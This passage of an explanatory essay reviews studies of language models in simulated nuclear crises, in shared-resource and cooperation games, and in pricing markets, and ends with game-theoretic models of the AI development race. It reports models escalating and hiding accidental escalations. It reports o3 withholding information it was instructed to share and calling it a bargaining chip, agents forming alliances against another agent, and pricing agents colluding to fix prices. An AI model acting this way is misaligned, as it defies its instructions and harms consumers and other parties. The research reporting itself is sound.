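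When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game ran for the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 lost when it showed similar restraint against other models, because they learned that they could escalate safely.

### Accidents and misreadings

Payne also built accidents into the games. Once a player took any nuclear-level action, even an announcement, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the computer would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only that player learned that this was an accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

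The models' response to these accidents comes closest to what Jervis described. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although they had been prompted to consider doing so. Opponents took the accidents as signs that the other side was aggressive or unreliable. Silence can be sensible for a player who wants to look tough, and several models planned to exploit the fear an accident had caused. But silence also deprives both sides of the reassurance that could stop a spiral of escalation.

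Claude sometimes understood the security dilemma very well, but this did not always stop it from escalating. In one game it noted that "rational defensive actions appear as aggressive preparations to the other side" and chose to de-escalate. In another, against a copy of itself, it described a dangerous spiral and then ordered multiple nuclear strikes, because it thought backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

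Three of the 21 games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned its choice into all-out war. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the accident rule could only make actions more severe, and that Payne still counts the results as GPT-5.2's behaviour.

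The objection is sound for all-out war. GPT-5.2 never chose it, so the 14 percent in the table should be zero if the table is meant to show the model's choices. The rule could also have inflated the figures for tactical use, because the most serious threat below tactical use was only one step short of a limited strike. Real crises include accidents, so the rule has a purpose, but a test of the models' own choices should report those choices separately.

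### What the 95 percent refers to

News reports about the study often gave a figure of 95 percent but disagreed on what it measured. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling (threats, alerts and similar moves). On the same page, Payne applies it to tactical nuclear use, as does Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games*.

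Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use at least once in 20 of the 21 games, also 95 percent. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The claim about tactical use spread most widely. In his summary for King's College London, *Shall we play a game*, Payne also calls nuclear use "near-universal".

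The 95 percent figure is much higher than the share of actions in which the models chose nuclear weapons. That share was at most 11 percent even for the most aggressive model, according to the critical essay, which reads the numbers from one of Payne's charts. The figure is also higher than the rates for individual models, which ran from 64 to 86 percent.

In Payne's simulations, opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after any nuclear-level action, including threats, and less than a fifth of the time after an action at the tactical level or above. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) misreports the 25 percent as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons.

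### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with many separate questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers.

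In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of those answers recommended threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

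Models that were forceful on one subject were often mild on another. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most of the others. Almost every answer from every model was that a country without nuclear weapons should not build them.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. This figure overstates the instability, because agreement across five runs is a strict test. A model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would give the same answer in all five runs only 44 percent of the time. But it would give the same answer in at least four runs 84 percent of the time, and the real models did so on only 67 percent of prompts. On 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some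 runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be very different.

Changing the country's name affected the models' answers more than adding pressure to the scenario did. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the nation's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the share by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, since their real nuclear policies differ. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

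Nuclear use was rare in this study but common in Payne's games, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the gap comes from counting nuclear use per decision rather than per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 30 decisions between the two players. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the studies, such as the choice of models, the way players reacted to each other, the deadlines, or the rule that aggression won territory.

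### Why do the models escalate?

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models themselves. In one scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, whereas GPT-5.2's game against itself stayed calm for 40 turns. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 tend toward restraint, except when defeat looks certain. Rivera and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-4-Base, which lacks this training, also suggests that training strongly affects behavior. But GPT-5.2's tendency toward restraint changes so much with a deadline that such tendencies can explain only part of what a model will do.

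Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. Famous books on nuclear strategy, including those of Schelling and Jervis, are largely about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about ending a nuclear war early or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they express their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public record would get a distorted picture of how leaders think. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar cause in 2024 but did not test it.

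Jensen and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Changing only a country's name changed the models' answers, so the models must have been drawing on what they had learned about that country. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But all the leading models were presumably trained on the famous strategists' texts. Those texts may explain why the models share a tendency to threaten, but they can't easily explain why the models still differ widely. GLM, for example, chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE.

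In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the objective the game gives the player. They had AI players lead two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. At first, they avoided war, though they made some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

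League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but their games without nuclear use are hard to reconcile with a general rate of 95 percent. Three such games in a row would have a 1 in 8,000 chance at that rate, compared with about one in three if the true rate were 30 percent. The results suggest that the design of the game affects how often nuclear weapons are used, but they don't show that nuclear use is rare when players set their own aims.

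Rivera and colleagues found some evidence that the objective is a cause. When they removed the nations' goals from the instructions, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 didn't change significantly, but they had rarely taken severe actions to begin with.

These explanations can all be partly right. A model may have learned from its training text that nuclear threats win disputes, and act on this only when someone tells it to win one. Its later training may determine how far it escalates.

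### An experiment that could separate the causes

League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no set objective and no fixed list of moves. League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed version of a model and one scenario. The model would receive an objective in half the games and set its own in the other half. Within each half, it would choose moves from a list in some games and write its own in others. They estimate that the experiment would take a few hundred runs.

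Suppose the researchers play 100 games of each of the four kinds. If nuclear use occurs in about 10 percent of games without a set objective and 60 percent of games with one, whether or not there is a list, the objective causes the difference. If nuclear use is high only when the model chooses from a list, the earlier studies may have measured the effect of listing nuclear strikes as an option. If it is high in all four kinds, the model or the scenario is probably the cause.

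The experiment couldn't separate the effect of the texts a model was trained on from that of its later training, because both would stay the same throughout. Repeating it with other models, as League and Dawson also suggest, would help only a little, since different models usually differ in both. A direct test of Panda and Reddie's explanation would compare two versions of a model that differ only in their training texts. For example, one version could also be trained on many accounts of crises that ended in compromise. Anthropic reduced blackmail with stories about well-behaved AIs, which suggests that such texts could have an effect.

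Even if League and Dawson are right, the result wouldn't be very reassuring. Rivera and colleagues point out that governments would also give their AI advisers objectives. "Settle the dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary objective, but it leaves out most of what people would want a crisis adviser to take into account.

### From simulations to real decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is therefore more likely to summarise intelligence or suggest options than to order a strike. It could still influence the outcome, because people under pressure may accept its advice with little thought. None of the experiments measured this influence. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, the experts and models played separately, so the results can't show whether a model's advice would have changed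 the experts' decisions.

Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by language models provide evidence about the models and very little about how people would behave. League and Dawson accept this, but think teams of people and AI systems will make many future decisions, so the models' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as a wargame. Neither thinks Payne's results give the probability of a real nuclear war.

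More runs wouldn't supply that probability either, because a biased model repeats its error. League and Dawson compare it to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Researchers need outside evidence to check the model against, and there has been no war between nuclear powers that could provide it. Past crises are an imperfect substitute, because models may know how they ended. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

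Simulations are better at showing what can happen than how often it will. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends using them to map possible routes to escalation instead of predicting outcomes. Payne's games with GPT-5.2, for example, show that a model can look safe in a test without a deadline and act very differently when time is running out, which is a good reason to test any model meant to advise the military under both conditions. To learn whether this behaviour would make a real crisis more dangerous, researchers would have to give teams of experts the same simulated crisis, some with the model's advice and some without, and compare their decisions.

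## Can well-behaved AI agents produce a bad result together?

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time, repeatedly checking that each does its job well without hurting anyone. Such tests can miss harm that appears only when many agents act at once. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of an online service shared by many AI assistants, each working for a different user. (An LLM is a large language model.) An assistant that sends a lot of requests gets its user's work done sooner, but if most assistants do this, the service slows down for everyone. Each would pass a test on its own, because one assistant can't overload the service. Some small code-hosting sites have already gone offline in a similar way, when programs collecting training data for language models competed to download from them.

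The assistants are in the same position as the users in the worked example of a social dilemma. Each assistant's user gets the whole benefit of an extra request but bears only a tiny part of the delay it causes.

Many of the agents may also be copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 assistants share a service that can handle heavy use by 200 of them, and each has a 10 percent chance of deciding on heavy use. If they decide independently, about 100 do so and the service practically never fails. If they are copies that react identically to the same news, there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 do so and the service fails. Someone testing a single assistant would measure 10 percent in both cases. Real copies have different users and some randomness in their answers, so their behavior falls somewhere between these two cases.

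### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models could manage a commons. Five agents, all running the same model, fish for up to 12 months in a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what the others took and discuss it. If at least 5 tons of fish remain, the stock then doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons. Otherwise, the fish die out.

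The agents can each take 10 tons per month indefinitely, but if each takes 12, they empty the lake in the third month. After the first month, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. After the second, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents want in the third month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but its groups lasted all 12 months in only 53 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 40 percent for GPT-4-turbo. Most of the other models never lasted the year, and several usually ruined the resource in the first month.

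The models seem to have failed at least as much from poor understanding as from greed. Those that were better at working out how much the group could safely take also kept the resource going longer. In another experiment, reminding each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable limit lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues connect this reminder with the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the reminder also stated the limit, which many models had trouble calculating, so the experiment can't show whether the moral idea or the arithmetic made the difference.

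Groups that had learned to cooperate were also vulnerable to outsiders. When a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average agent's total harvest fell by almost half.

### Groups of 64

A lake with five users who talk every month is a fairly easy commons to manage. Willis and colleagues tested much larger groups, whose members couldn't talk and knew only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They used three small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described strategies in words and then coded them as programs, which played 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. The researchers prompted the models to favour the group when writing half of the 9,216 strategies, and to favour themselves when writing the other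 half.

One of their three games is the public goods game, a standard test. Each player has one unit per round to keep or contribute. The contributions double, and all players share the result equally. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In a group of four, a player gets back half of the unit they contribute. In a group of 64, they get back only about 0.03 of it, so the temptation to keep it is much stronger.

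Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users whose assistants earned more. The table shows how well the groups were doing after 2,000 rounds of copying, where 0 percent is the lowest total the players could earn and 100 percent is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which requires half the group to contribute | 57% | 23% |
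| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with assistants told to favour themselves. In groups of four, chance sometimes brings together four cooperators, who do so well that other users copy them. This hardly ever happens in groups of 64.

The percentages are easy to misread. A score of 4 percent in the public goods game means that players earned about 1.04 units per round out of a possible 2, which is poor but not disastrous. The shared resource case is more worrying. A score of 15 percent there means less than a quarter of the largest possible harvest, because heavy use in the early rounds leaves little to harvest later.

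A group could do badly even when every agent in it was designed to benefit it. For example, 64 Gemini strategies written to favour the group scored only about 50 percent in the resource game. Gemini's group-minded strategies were more guarded than those of the other models. In the public goods game with four players, for instance, they typically cooperated only if all three other players had just done so.

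The simulation leaves out much of what sustains real commons. Its agents had no reputations and couldn't make agreements, and nobody ran the system or could change its rules. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of where copying successful neighbours could lead, not as a forecast.

### Stories and bare numbers

*GT-HarmBench* covers more serious situations. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios. Each is a game with two players, who each have two choices. In one, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival country faces the same choice. Each of the fifteen models tested played against a copy of itself.

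| Game | The difficulty | How often the pair reached the best joint result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by being selfish, whatever the other does | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to agree, but on different options | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays best, but only if the other does too | 57% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to yield, and if neither does, both suffer badly | 77% |
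| Coordination | Both must pick the same option without talking | 80% |
| No conflict | None | 100% |

Across all the scenarios, the pairs reached the best joint result 61 percent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 percent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 percent of the time.

Models sometimes did better when playing against a copy of themselves. In the coordination game, many models often picked whichever option came first, which works well if both copies see the same list. When the researchers shuffled the options, success fell by 10.5 percentage points. Results over all the games were also about 6 points lower when different models played each other. Being identical helps agents when they need to match, but it is dangerous when they share a service with limited capacity.

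The models' choices also depended on how a game was described. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the best joint result about 11 percentage points less common. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models made the selfish choice about 91 percent of the time.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same when six models played four bare games with instructions to maximise their own points. The average score was 7 on a scale from 0 (everyone is selfish) to 100 (everyone cooperates). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were almost always selfish in these games, but they cooperated 75 and 59 percent of the time, respectively, in Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma stories. So a model doesn't have one fixed level of cooperation. A business agent told only to maximise profit is probably closer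 to the bare games than to the stories.

### When helping costs nothing

In a social dilemma, a selfish agent has a reason not to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Asking for a piece and sending one were both free, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and handed in finished work completed about 204 tasks.

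Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 65 percent. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50 percent.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 only had to answer, o3 reached 15 percent. Its written reasoning suggests a cause. About 39 percent of o3's private notes talked about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained nothing like this.

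Withholding is a less convincing explanation for o3-mini, which answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary version. Its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when the software made requests on its behalf. The large number of automatic messages may have confused it.

Agents can also fail together by agreeing too easily. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 kinds of group failure. In one test, agents discussed a question over several rounds, and the group moved towards the majority's opinion even when the moderator initially disagreed. In another, agents dropped a plan that met the required standards because an agent presented as an authority preferred something else. Treating other agents' opinions as evidence is usually sensible, but these agents gave them too much weight, and the groups failed even though no agent was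 selfish.

### Do more capable models cooperate better?

Studies differ on whether more capable models cooperate better. In GovSim, the strongest models of 2024 did best. In the bare games of Tewolde and colleagues, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, whereas newer models almost never did. Cobben and colleagues found no clear pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 87 percent, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 81 percent and Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model than Llama, scored 46 percent.

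Yadav and colleagues compared their results with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. The correlation was close to zero (0.16), but with only eight models, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. The striking contrast between o3 and o3-mini doesn't show that cooperation generally falls as ability rises.

Much of the disagreement disappears if ability mainly helps a model find the choice that its instructions and the rules reward. In GovSim, even a selfish fisher wants the lake to last, so understanding the lake better leads to more restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, understanding the game better leads a selfish player to defect (make the selfish choice). When Tewolde and colleagues let the models play repeatedly with the same partner, use a mediator or sign contracts, the newer models mostly cooperated,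 and GPT-4o earned the least. This fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that better models will have less trouble coordinating but may still come into conflict.

o3's behaviour doesn't fit, because the model withheld information it had been told to share and gained nothing by doing so. Its training may have rewarded bargaining in situations where it made sense, but nobody has tested this.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

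In the examples so far, the group did better whenever its members cooperated. But a few agents can also cooperate against everyone else, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Huang and colleagues produced a small example in which three agents, A, B and C, each needed ten hours on a shared processor, but only 20 hours were cheap. Each job had a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and an agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. A went first, and in four of six trials it moved C to the front. It never did this for B, who was already next in line. C often returned the favour. When A and C helped each other, they used up all 20 cheap hours, and B couldn't afford to finish. In one run, A explained its choice as "Creating an ally". When helping another agent cost $80, the alliance broke up sooner.

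Pricing is the best-studied case and the closest to everyday use. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 10. Each day, a hundred customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and nobody will pay more than 20. If both shops charge 20, each earns 500 a day. A shop that cuts its price to 19 earns 900 for a day. But if its rival responds the next day and both end up charging 11, each earns only 50 a day from then on, so the shop that cut its price gains 400 once and loses 450 every day after that.

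A shop that expects this response will leave its price at 20, and the two shops never have to discuss it. Both earn more, while their customers, who had no say in it, pay 2,000 a day instead of 1,100. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

Software can learn to collude without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries actions and keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from each. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

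Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, without a long period of trial and error. Small, innocent-looking changes to the wording of the agents' instructions greatly affected how high prices went. Prices were high partly because the agents acted to avoid a price war.

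If sellers can talk to each other, they may collude openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which models from every major developer had the goal of maximising profit and could use a chat channel. They repeatedly used the channel to form cartels. One seller proposed an exact price for the next round and said nobody should undercut it.

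Huang and colleagues got more mixed results in a market with three sellers that could message one another. They ran it five times with each of three prompts. Prices rose or stayed high in one run with the basic prompt, in none when the prompt advised the agents to value long-term returns, and in three when it also gave them a patient personality. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance.

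### What the newest pricing studies found

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market like the one in the example, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. They first tested seven standard pricing programs against one another and against copies of themselves. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled close to the competitive price. This result is much more reassuring than the one from 2020. Bichler and colleagues note that later research found that collusion between Q-learning programs depends on their settings and the kind of market.

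Whether language models kept prices high in this same market depended on how the researchers set them up. Agents that chose a new price every round, after reading the full record of their rival's prices, could keep prices well above cost. But agents that revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. In some mixed pairs, one agent held its price high while the other kept undercutting it slightly, and both charged more than the competitive price.

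Differences between sellers can break up collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that an impatient seller has more reason to cut its price. In the example of the two shops, a shop does better by undercutting if it values each day's profit at less than about 47 percent of the previous day's. Similarity may make collusion easier. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, studied how this can happen when two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model.

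Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, but it points in the same direction. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a study of German petrol stations with one local competitor. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped each station manage its costs, one would expect margins to rise in both cases. But this software wasn't based on language models, and collusion is harder to sustain in markets with more sellers.

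### Which changes helped?

Researchers have tried many ways to make groups of agents cooperate. The results in the table come from different games and scales, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Change | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letting agents talk each month | Piatti and colleagues | Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more |
| Reminding agents what happens if everyone exceeds the limit | Piatti and colleagues | Groups survived 4 months longer |
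| Playing repeatedly with the same partner | Tewolde and colleagues | Score rose from 7 to 59 |
| Showing a new partner's past choices | Tewolde and colleagues | Score rose from 7 to 32 |
| Letting a mediator choose for the players | Tewolde and colleagues | Score rose from 7 to 70 |
| Binding contracts with payments | Tewolde and colleagues | Score rose from 7 to 80 |
| A trusted mediator's private advice | Cobben and colleagues | Best joint results rose from 62% to about 93% |
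| Exact instructions to ask, share and submit | Yadav and colleagues | o3 completed 83% more tasks |
| A small bonus for sharing | Yadav and colleagues | o3 completed 191% more tasks |

Repetition encourages cooperation because a player who defects now can lose points in later rounds. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. After each round there is an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 10 points each. If one defects at the start and the other never cooperates again, the defector can expect 7. The shops kept their prices high for the same reason.

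In *CoopEval*, each model proposed a design for a mediator or contract, and the players voted on which to use. A mediator could, for example, cooperate on the players' behalf, but only if all of them let it decide for them. A contract could require a player who defects to compensate the others.

In theory, reputation can support full cooperation, but the models used it poorly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Adding information about those partners' own past partners reduced the score from 32 to 23.

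Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. The score fell from 7 to 2 without any of these rules, but rose to nearly 100 with repetition, mediators or contracts. This helps explain the bleak result of Willis and colleagues, whose simulated users also copied success. Copying spreads whatever behaviour the rules reward, and no rules in that simulation rewarded cooperation in large groups.

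The effect of a remedy depends on how it is implemented. Tewolde and colleagues used software to enforce contracts, while Cobben and colleagues only described contracts in the prompt, which raised the share of best joint results by 3 percentage points. In Chicken, such contracts made the results much worse. The share of games in which neither side yielded rose from 6 to 38 percent, because many models went straight ahead after reading that the other side would yield. Exchanging messages instead raised that share from 6 to 26 percent. Penalties for breaking an agreement improved the overall results, but by less than a mediator did.

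Hiding information also had mixed effects. When Yadav and colleagues stopped agents from seeing public messages, their own earlier notes, and one another's revenue, o3-mini completed 29 percent more tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 percent fewer, possibly because it had been using the public information to coordinate.

Remedies that help a group cooperate can hurt the public when the group's members are sellers. Communication that helps fishers avoid overfishing a lake can also help sellers fix prices. Before adding a chat channel or a mediator, designers need to ask whether everyone who could be harmed has a say. Limiting what pricing agents see of their rivals' prices is promising, but a seller who profits from high prices has no reason to do this voluntarily. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, warning agents not to collude often failed when nothing in the market enforced the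 warning. Bichler and colleagues advise competition authorities to examine how a company has set up its agents, as well as the prompt and the model.

### How much can games tell us?

These games are much simpler than the situations they represent. Most offer two choices, fixed payoffs and no way to leave. Real agents can ask their users, report a problem or look for a third option, and the companies that run shared services can limit heavy users. But the petrol station example comes from a real market, and almost none of the agents in the Hugging Face incident considered alerting a person, although they had many options.

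Prompts clearly drive much of the behaviour. If a model has been told to maximise its own points, we learn little about its character from seeing it act selfishly. The same problem came up with simulated nuclear crises, where the objective given to the players may explain much of the escalation. But companies will give their agents objectives too, and "maximise profit" is a likely one. We can reasonably conclude that ordinary instructions are enough to produce these failures, but the 39 percent failure rate in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios isn't an estimate of how often real encounters would go wrong.

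The strongest objection is that none of these results is close to a catastrophe. High prices cost people money, but a regulator can fine the sellers and prices can come down. The models also behaved better when the danger was plain. They did much better in Chicken, where the outcome is disastrous if neither player backs down, than in the prisoner's dilemma.

Even so, a small failure rate could matter when encounters are frequent. In 6 percent of Chicken games without any added agreement, neither side yielded. If 20 separate crises each carried that risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 71 percent. But real crises of that severity are rare, and people usually have some time to step in. None of these experiments included a human operator who could watch the group and stop it, so they don't show how often someone would notice the problem in time.

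## Why do AI developers race when many of them fear the result?

The companies that build AI agents also compete with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic are both still building more capable models, though some of their staff fear the contest will end badly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

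AI developers race partly for money and ambition. But people who care mainly about safety can also face *race dynamics*, the pressure on competing developers or states to move faster and spend less on safety than they would if they could agree.

### The more careful developer

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the best-known argument for taking part in the race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company. Rivals can adopt its published safety methods, and they have to match its good practices to attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in that practice. This "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company,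 but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Suppose a developer thinks that a rival working alone would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that its own, more careful work would have a 10 percent chance. If it joins and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15 percent. But competition makes both hurry. If hurrying adds 5 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk returns to 20 percent, the same as if the developer had stayed out. If it adds 10, the overall risk is 25 percent, and staying out would have been safer.

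Two rival developers may each believe they are the more careful one, but they can't both be right. Each knows its own precautions much better than the other's, so it can easily make an honest mistake, and each has a commercial reason to believe it is the more careful one.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which every team would rather avoid a disaster. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

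A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, came close to an enmity of 1 when he said, according to Axios, that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

Suppose two teams have µ = 1.5 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Since winning is worth 1, this raises its expected value by about 0.0067. The added risk lowers its expected value by only 0.005, because the risk matters only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Both teams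 therefore cut safety. Winning becomes less valuable as safety falls, so they stop at s = 0.75, where the gain from another cut of 0.01 is 0.0067 × 0.75 = 0.005, the same as the loss.

At this Nash equilibrium, the chance of a disaster is 25 percent and each team's expected payoff is 0.375. Both teams would have been better off if both had chosen complete safety.

The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of disaster in other cases, all with µ = 1.5.

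| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, because a team gains less by overtaking a rival. More teams usually make it more dangerous. A team in a five-way race would win only a fifth of the time even if it took no extra risks, so it has less to lose by taking them. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams but 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

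Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners on safety. In the two-team case with an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can go no higher than 0.2, because the second team would then find it worthwhile to overtake.

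The percentages aren't estimates for real companies. The model has a single winner and no customers, courts or regulators, and its teams can't learn from a small accident and change course. The model still shows that a race can be dangerous even when a disaster would hurt the winner as much as everyone else.

### When the prize is worth less than nothing

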